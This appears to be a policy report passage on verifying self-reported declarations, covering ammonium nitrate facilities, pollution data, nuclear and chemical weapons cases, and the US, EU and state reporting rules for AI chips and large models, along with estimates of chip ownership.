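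By August 2013, 1,345 facilities in 47 states had told DHS that they held reportable amounts of ammonium nitrate. GAO could not determine how many others should have reported, and DHS officials acknowledged that some facilities might be ignoring the rule.

GAO compared the DHS list with state records from Texas and Alabama. The records did not match, and they showed that more facilities had ammonium nitrate than had reported to DHS. Not every facility missing from the DHS list had broken the law. A warehouse with 12,000 pounds loose in a bin might appear only on the state's list, while a shop with 3,000 pounds in bulk bags might appear only on the federal one. Finding the violations would have required checking how each missing facility stored its fertilizer and whether it was exempt.

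GAO also asked for records from Missouri and Tennessee, which together used about 37% of the country's ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Officials there would answer only written questions about specific facilities. GAO could not ask such questions because it had no complete list of facilities, and it had requested the records to get one.

After the explosion, President Obama ordered federal agencies to cooperate more closely on chemical safety. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* notes that a working group then began sharing information to identify more facilities that DHS should regulate. This was an easy remedy, since West's own report was already in government files, but it could only find facilities that had reported to at least one agency. Two years after the explosion, GAO found that DHS still lacked reasonable assurance that it had identified all the highest-risk chemical facilities,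 according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015).

GAO also found errors in the reports that DHS did receive. It tested a random sample of the data that facilities submitted between 2007 and 2015, and recommended that DHS verify one of the figures that facilities supply about the danger from a toxic release. DHS had been using these figures to decide which facilities posed a high risk, so a facility could escape closer regulation through a mistake in its own report.

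### Pollution reports and air monitors

The US Toxics Release Inventory depends on reports from the plants that release the chemicals. In general, a plant in a covered industry with at least ten employees must report its releases of a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Some chemicals, including lead, have much lower thresholds. Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

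De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Plants reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in the chemicals' concentrations.

The comparison cannot show which plants under-reported. Suppose the plants near a monitor report a 60% fall in their emissions of a chemical, but its measured concentration falls by only 10%. Some of the plants may have under-reported, but traffic or plants below the reporting threshold may also emit the chemical, and the wind may have changed.

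The researchers also looked for signs of misreporting in the numbers themselves. In many large sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. This regularity is called Benford's law, and it gives the expected share of figures with first digit *d* as:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the figures should therefore begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. If the monitors' readings for a chemical follow the pattern, the plants' reports should too, and a clear departure is a reason to check the reports more closely.

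Later work is more reassuring. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same kind of test and found that lead reports had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle. A later test found that the inventory's release and disposal data fit Benford's law and showed no sign of widespread errors.

Emissions figures can pass a Benford's law test and still be wrong. If every plant reported half its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the figures by the same number does not change the pattern. The test may detect invented numbers, but not consistent under-reporting, so regulators still need monitors.

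### How nuclear accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks countries' declarations of nuclear material by tracking the material as it enters, moves through and leaves each facility. For a given period, the accounts should balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives or produces 50 kg, and ships out 30 kg, including waste. It should have 220 kg left. If inspectors measure 218 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. A 1% error in measuring the closing stock would be enough to explain the difference. Inspectors would worry more if the difference were larger than the likely error, or if some material went missing every year.

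The balance can miss material that never entered the accounts. If the plant's owner hides 10 kg before the first declaration and keeps it hidden, the opening and closing stocks are both 10 kg too low, and the accounts still balance. Inspectors therefore need another way to check a country's first declaration.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992 and required it to declare all the nuclear material covered by the agreement. North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Agreement*. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated. It claimed to have extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

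Technicians extract plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel and separating it chemically, which leaves radioactive waste. Traces of plutonium in the waste should contain the same mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the element) as the product, because both come from the same fuel. Some of the isotopes decay at known rates, so a laboratory can use the mix to estimate when the separation took place.

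The IAEA analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste and found that the two did not match. It later explained that the composition of the waste indicated that North Korea had produced some plutonium it had not declared. The analyses also suggested several separate operations. But the IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, because they came from a small part of the waste and estimating the total would have required finding and measuring the rest.

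The IAEA therefore asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, its officials explained that they needed samples from the underground level of a building they had visited in September, according to the IAEA. North Korea refused access to the two sites. The agency then demanded a special inspection, which it can do when the information from a country is not enough for the agency to do its job. It had never before used this power over suspected undeclared material.

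Another source of evidence was the fuel still in North Korea's reactor. Inspectors could have sampled rods from known positions to estimate how long each had been there. If some rods were newer than North Korea claimed, it might have removed the originals and extracted their plutonium. But in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting inspectors take proper samples. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency might lose its chance to find out whether North Korea had diverted plutonium. Workers then put the rods into storage baskets in no particular order. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* calls this intentional and says it made the planned tests impossible.

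The inspectors had proved within months that the declaration was wrong, but they could not find out by how much because North Korea controlled the remaining evidence.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no reporting threshold for weapons, so a country that joins must declare all of its chemical weapons and the facilities that produced them. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation later destroyed all of them, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

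Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. The OPCW also found that Syria's air force had used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine gas, and in 2021 it took away the country's voting rights, as Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* recounts. A country that had given up all its chemical weapons should have had no sarin, although having chlorine proves little because it has many industrial uses. In 2023 the OPCW said it still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

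President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new government promised to help. In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared locations and found what the declaration had left out:

- More than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it, according to the Syrian rights group SNHR.
- Rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, and bombs matching those used in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.
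- Thousands of pages of documents.

In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to Syria's declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role in Removing the Legacy of Assad's Programme* (2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that was probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Syria's foreign minister has said that nobody yet knows the full extent of the old programme.

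OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they could not search sites that the Assad government kept closed. The new government let them in, arranged interviews with witnesses and handed over more than 100,000 pages of records. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) also links the discovery to the new government's promise to help. If Assad had stayed in power, the OPCW might still have only a list of inconsistencies in the declaration.

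Syria's case also shows why the percentage of a stock that a country has declared can be misleading. If the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared had been 99% of its stock, the undeclared 1% would have been about 13 tonnes.

### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran had declared large stocks of enriched uranium, and until June 2025 IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost every day. Their last estimate of the stocks included about 440 kg enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over a separate issue, its failure to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations.

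Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). According to this text, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Another war began in February 2026.

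In a report dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA states that inspectors still cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown. Both figures describe what Iran had before the attacks. Since then the IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors treat an earlier measurement as still valid, so it does not know what has been moved or how much is left.

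The IAEA concluded only that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted the uranium to a weapon. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, as reported in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but inspectors have never seen it. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

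Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but has kept them out of its other main facilities. It says it can't discuss restarting inspections while the US president threatens to attack those facilities, and it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The IAEA replies that Iran's obligations remain in force, and in September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Whatever Iran's intentions, a holder that fears an attack has a reason to hide where its stock is. Inspectors can reduce that fear by protecting confidential information, but a promise of confidentiality is less reassuring after declared sites have been bombed.

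Unlike the other failures, this one was obvious from the start, because inspectors knew exactly which stock they could no longer see. A regulator that has never inspected anything cannot detect a failure this way.

### Why the known cases understate the total

False or missing declarations are best documented where other evidence happened to exist. DHS might never have learned that West's depot had failed to report if the depot had not caught fire. Associated Press journalists spent a month collecting public records on ammonium nitrate in 28 states and found more than 120 storage facilities with schools, nursing homes or hospitals inside the area an explosion could devastate. Even so, PBS reports that poor information sharing left other facilities around the country unknown.

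Often nobody checks self-reported figures. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* considers figures on prisons, COVID-19 cases, toxic releases and fish catches, and finds few reported attempts to check the accuracy of such data in the social sciences, although researchers use it widely. When officials do check, the holder may limit what they can inspect. The IAEA knew that North Korea's declaration was false but could not quantify the missing plutonium, so a total of confirmed missing material would include none of it.

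Insiders can reveal stocks that inspectors cannot reach, just as the UBS employee revealed hidden bank accounts. The US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information. A reward may therefore produce useful tips but make the holder less willing to admit inspectors.

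Some apparent gaps turn out to be innocent. In discussing North Korea, the IAEA noted that many declarations contain mistakes and that closer investigation usually resolves them. It had resolved some of the smaller inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration this way. Counting every mismatch between two sets of records would therefore overstate deliberate under-reporting, although counting only proven cases understates it.

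These five cases cannot show how common false declarations are, because they are all examples of failure. GAO's random sample of chemical reports came closer to measuring a rate, but it left out those who had never filed, as does the UK's Register of Overseas Entities. Sellers' records of everyone who had bought ammonium nitrate might have revealed some of the people who hadn't filed chemical reports.

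## Reporting rules for AI compute and models

In October 2023 the US government set out to require everyone with a very large AI cluster to report it. President Trump cancelled the plan fifteen months later, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule. US law now requires chip reports mainly from suppliers, and these reports cover a small part of the trade. The EU, California and New York instead require reports from model developers, and decide who must file largely by how much computing was used in training. Even with all these reports combined, a government could not list everyone who holds a large stock of chips.

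### The plan to register US clusters

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster report it, including its location and total computing power. Developers of the largest models would have to report their training activities, who possessed the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

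The reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. The machines had to be in a single data centre and joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, so that they could work on one training run. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

A company could have held more than 101,000 H100s without having to report them, because the order did not add together chips at different sites. If it had 60,000 at each of two sites, neither site would have reached the threshold, measured at 16 bits. But the order did not specify a bit length, and at 8 bits about 50,500 H100s at one site would have reached the threshold.

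In September 2024 BIS proposed a detailed rule that raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and made clear that sparsity did not count. Each quarter, US companies and anyone else in the United States would have had to tell BIS if they had crossed either threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about their training, weights and safety tests, with 30 days to answer.

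BIS expected at most 15 filers, so its staff could have read each filer's answers closely, whereas nobody at the SEC was assigned to read the thousands of Form 13F filings. Because companies had to report plans, BIS would also have learned of some clusters before anyone switched them on.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industry. The Act keeps the answers confidential in most cases and allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises, although the proposal relied on written questions. The maximum penalty for wilfully failing to report is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. If H100s cost $25,000 each, a cluster at the threshold would be worth about $2.5 billion, so the fine alone would be a weak deterrent. Prison is a more serious threat, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate.

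Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never issued a final version of the rule.

In January 2024, Commerce had also proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This intermediary report would have covered foreign developers who rented chips from US companies. The cluster rule would have missed these developers because they possessed no cluster.

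### The licence threshold of November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the change to a new executive order on terminology. Anyone searching US regulations for AI rules now has to look for both terms.

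When a supplier knows where its chips are going, the 12 million TPP threshold applies to the computing that a foreign data centre provides to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) traces this headquarters test to an earlier rule on chip sales, from November 2023, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

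The National Law Review has worked out how much hardware exceeds the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200, a newer Nvidia chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B300s, newer still | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the Diffusion Rule would have counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new rule counts chips that restricted companies can use, whoever owns them. Under the new rule, a data centre with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers has a count of zero.

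The rule calculates "aggregate TPP" by adding up the TPP of the chips in a group, so the total does not depend on how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, though it can do only about a fiftieth as much training.

### Whose computing counts towards the total

The rule can add together data centres that are linked physically or digitally, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), so even sites in different countries can count as one. This is stricter than the 2023 order, which counted only machines in the same data centre.

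According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine the computing power rented to separate customers. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing for each customer group. If BIS intends operators to count all restricted customers together, an operator following that advice could exceed the threshold without noticing.

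Lawyers are already advising clients on how to organise their data centres around the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites assess whether BIS would add them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest. That could be a sensible way to keep accurate records, but also a way to stay below 12 million TPP.

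The rule also covers computing that restricted companies get indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that it can apply even if a data centre's customer has no link to a restricted country, as long as the customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or just provides models to it. The data centre may therefore need to know what its customers' customers are doing, which is information it would not get from an ordinary rental contract.

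### What suppliers must find out

Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects them to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

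This gives data centres a reason to cooperate, since a supplier may refuse to sell to one that doesn't. It also makes private companies do much of the checking, as the CFTC does when it requires brokers to report their customers' positions. But a broker can see those positions in its own accounts, while a chip supplier has to rely on what the data centre says about its customers.

According to the preamble, asking about ownership and control should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that split from a Chinese games company, is one case that has given US officials reason to worry about such changes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the requirement as broadening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Under this reading, a Singapore company with mostly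 local shareholders could still count as Chinese if someone in China controlled it.

The data centre itself may also need a licence later, in addition to the supplier's duties. If it buys chips for local customers and then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same room and the data centre took no part in importing them.

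Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

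### An older test with no minimum size

BIS also says that an older control already requires a licence if a restricted company buys the chips or is the main remote user of the data centre, which means using more than 50% of its computing. This test has no minimum size. Here are two examples:

- A Chinese company uses 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre. It has access to only 4.7 million TPP, but it uses 60% of the computing, so the older control applies.
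- A Chinese company uses 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre. It uses only 1% of the computing, but it has access to 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

BIS wants companies that have broken the older control to disclose their violations voluntarily. They may be reluctant, because BIS's earlier advice suggested that their conduct was allowed. BIS gave that advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

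The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. As the National Law Review explains, chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia does not trigger the rule.

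### Monthly reports from chip suppliers

The licence threshold does not require anyone to report how much computing power they hold. The rule's closest equivalent to a general reporting duty is the monthly report on chips bound for US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are more likely to divert chips. Without the reports, these shipments would need a licence.

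Law firms have described this duty inconsistently. Katten says in its list of key points that the US-headquartered recipients must report, but says in its main text that the exporter must. Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and WilmerHale place the duty on the supplier, whether it exports the chips, ships them on from a foreign country or transfers them within one. This reading fits the report's contents, which are mostly details of a sale. Each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction.

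A report must state the parties, the product, the quantity, the final destination, any additional end users, the chips' total processing performance (TPP) and the date.

Suppose a server maker ships 1,000 B200s to a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia on Monday 30 November 2026. Its report is due the next day. BIS will learn that 36 million TPP is going to that data centre, who is buying it and which company is the ultimate parent. There is no reporting threshold, so a shipment of ten chips would need a report too, and the supplier can't avoid reporting a large order by splitting it into small ones.

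BIS cannot use these reports to calculate how many chips the cloud company has in Malaysia. The reports leave out everything delivered before 19 November, so BIS will have what nuclear accounting would call a record of receipts but no opening stock. They also will not show when chips break down, or when their owner moves them to a country where the licence requirement does not apply. They do not cover the company's chips in Ohio or Ireland.

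The rule requires another report when a data centre provides restricted companies with computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier needs no licence if it tells BIS who the customer is, how much computing the customer gets, measured in aggregate TPP, and what checks the supplier has made. The rule is unclear about when this exemption applies. Katten points out that, under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, and advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

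BIS also collects some information about users through licence applications. Under a January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026), certain applicants must list remote end users that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The list must include users of all sizes, but BIS receives it only from applicants.

Penalties for breaking US export rules are much larger than those under the Defense Production Act. The civil maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which for a $30 million shipment is $60 million. Deliberate violations can lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A supplier that fails to report may also lose its licence exemption, which depends on the reports, and so may have shipped the chips without a licence it needed.

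### Malaysia's plans

Malaysia may eventually know more about the chips on its territory than the United States does. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced US AI chips. It also plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use.

Import declarations would give Malaysia a record of chips coming in, which it could compare with its permits for chips going out. They would cover chips bought by companies from any country, whereas the US monthly reports cover only those going to US-headquartered recipients. Malaysia could also check declarations against power use. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them would draw up to 0.7 megawatts. If a data centre declared that many but used 10 megawatts, its operator would need to explain the difference.

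### Notifying the EU about large models

The EU has no reporting threshold for chips. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the US figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

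A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that it thinks do pose one. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

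The Commission can check a notification by demanding documents and evaluating the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives a rough idea of how long the list could be. The Commission's list could be shorter without providers hiding models, because some of the models Epoch AI identified may not be on sale in the EU, and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

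### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The strictest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

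These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

The revenue condition leaves a gap. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and spent most of it on a training run, but sells nothing yet, does not count as a large developer. It must report serious incidents and publish some information when it releases a model, but it does not have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

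New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A dollar threshold would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

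New York will also require large developers to register with the state starting in November 2026. This will give a public authority a list of companies that have trained very large models, which neither California's law nor any current federal rule provides. But a cloud company that owns 500,000 chips and trains no large models would not have to register.

### Models that are never released

Suppose a large developer in California trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only for its own research. Whether any government hears about the model depends on what triggers the report:

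- Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, the developer would have had to notify BIS in the quarter when it first planned to start training within six months. Release made no difference.
- The November 2026 rule requires nothing from it, because the rule concerns chips and foreign data centres.
- The EU's rules apply mainly to models placed on the EU market. The Act's preamble says that a provider's duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could cite the first sentence and the Commission the second.
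- California should receive a summary of any assessment the developer makes of catastrophic risks from using the model internally. The state would learn something about the danger, but the law does not require the developer to declare how many operations it used or on which chips.

New York's Act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If all of the developer's work on this model is in California, New York may have the company on its register but not know about the model.

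The US government also briefly had a rule aimed at the weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning models with unpublished weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also extended US jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad. The November 2026 rule removed these unenforced controls. They would not have revealed the model in the example, because a developer that kept its weights in California would not have been exporting them.

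### Converting the thresholds

The thresholds for chips and for training can be compared by asking how long a given number of chips would take to train a model. Large training runs often achieve about 40% of the chips' theoretical peak. For a cluster at the 2023 order's threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table does the same for the other chip thresholds, assuming 16-bit operations:

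| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (2023 order and 2024 proposal) | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 26.9 million TPP (AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance) | 1,700 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| 12 million TPP (November 2026 rule) | 760 | 13 months | 10.6 years |

The two thresholds in the 2023 order are well matched, since anyone with a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in a month. But a developer could train such a model in two months with a cluster half the reportable size, and would have had to report only the model.

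The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP. That much computing could not train a 10²⁶ model in any useful time, but it could train one above the EU's threshold in a little over a year. It could also run existing models for many users. BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which helps explain the low threshold.

The 10²⁰ threshold in the 2023 order is equivalent to 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. This ratio doesn't measure how much stricter the newer rule is, because the two rules have different purposes. The 2023 order was meant to find the few organisations that could train the most capable models, so a low threshold would have added filers of little interest. The newer rule is meant to keep computing power from particular companies, and a high threshold would have let each of them rent tens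 of thousands of chips. Most large holders of chips have nothing to report under the newer rule at any threshold, because they are in the United States or have no restricted customers.

The EU and state thresholds count operations performed or planned for one model. A company could own a million chips, rent them all to others and never cross a threshold, while a developer could cross one using only rented chips.

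The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Unit | Who files | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and Commerce proposal: clusters | 10²⁰, with fast networking | FLOP/s | Holder of the cluster | BIS | $10,000 and a year in prison, if wilful | Order revoked in January 2025; rule never final |
| US order and Commerce proposal: models | 10²⁶ | FLOP | Developer | BIS | Same | Same |
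| US licence for foreign data centres | 12 million available to restricted companies | Aggregate TPP | Supplier or data centre applies | BIS | Civil: twice the transaction's value or $300,000 (adjusted). Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US monthly reports, five countries | Any shipment of covered chips to a US-headquartered recipient | Shipment | Supplier | BIS | Same, and possible loss of the exemption | In force since 19 November 2026 |
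| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | FLOP | Provider of the model | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | 10²⁶, and $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | FLOP and dollars | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue | FLOP and dollars | Developer | State regulator | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration from November 2026; other duties from January 2027 |

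## The gap between known and actual AI compute

No government publishes a register of who holds AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate how much compute is missing from public view using sales figures, company accounts and satellite photographs. A chip without a publicly known owner is not necessarily under-reported, because most countries have no law requiring owners to declare their chips, and governments may know about holdings that they don't publish.

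### The chip balance

Researchers can draw up a balance for chips much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. With retirements at zero, the balance is:

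20.2 million − 0 − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Koopmanschap and Barten give their total as a number of chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents, as in *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis that uses the same figure. The number of physical chips could be quite different. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, which came to about 852,000 H100-equivalents because many were faster than the H100.

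The total breaks down roughly as follows. The first row applies the 71% share that Epoch AI gives for the five largest US cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 million | 6% |
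| Other | 3.36 million | 17% |

The last two rows make up the 4.5 million. Epoch AI knows roughly how much compute Chinese companies have bought officially, but it counts them as one group and doesn't say which company has what. (The figure of about 10% for China given earlier comes from customs records and measures where chips are, not who owns them.)

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the "Other" owners as mainly smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. The group also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Some of these owners have disclosed what they hold; Tesla, for example, told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Much of the 3.36 million is therefore compute that nobody has yet sorted by owner, and there is no reason to assume the owners are hiding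 it.

### How Epoch AI traces chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates Microsoft's share from financial data, because nobody has counted the company's chips directly. It starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then compares financial analysts' estimates of how that half is divided with what each customer says it spends on buildings and equipment. It concludes that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

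Turning a share of revenue into a number of chips also requires an assumption about prices. Large customers probably pay 5–10% less per chip than others do. If they account for half of the market, they get about 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

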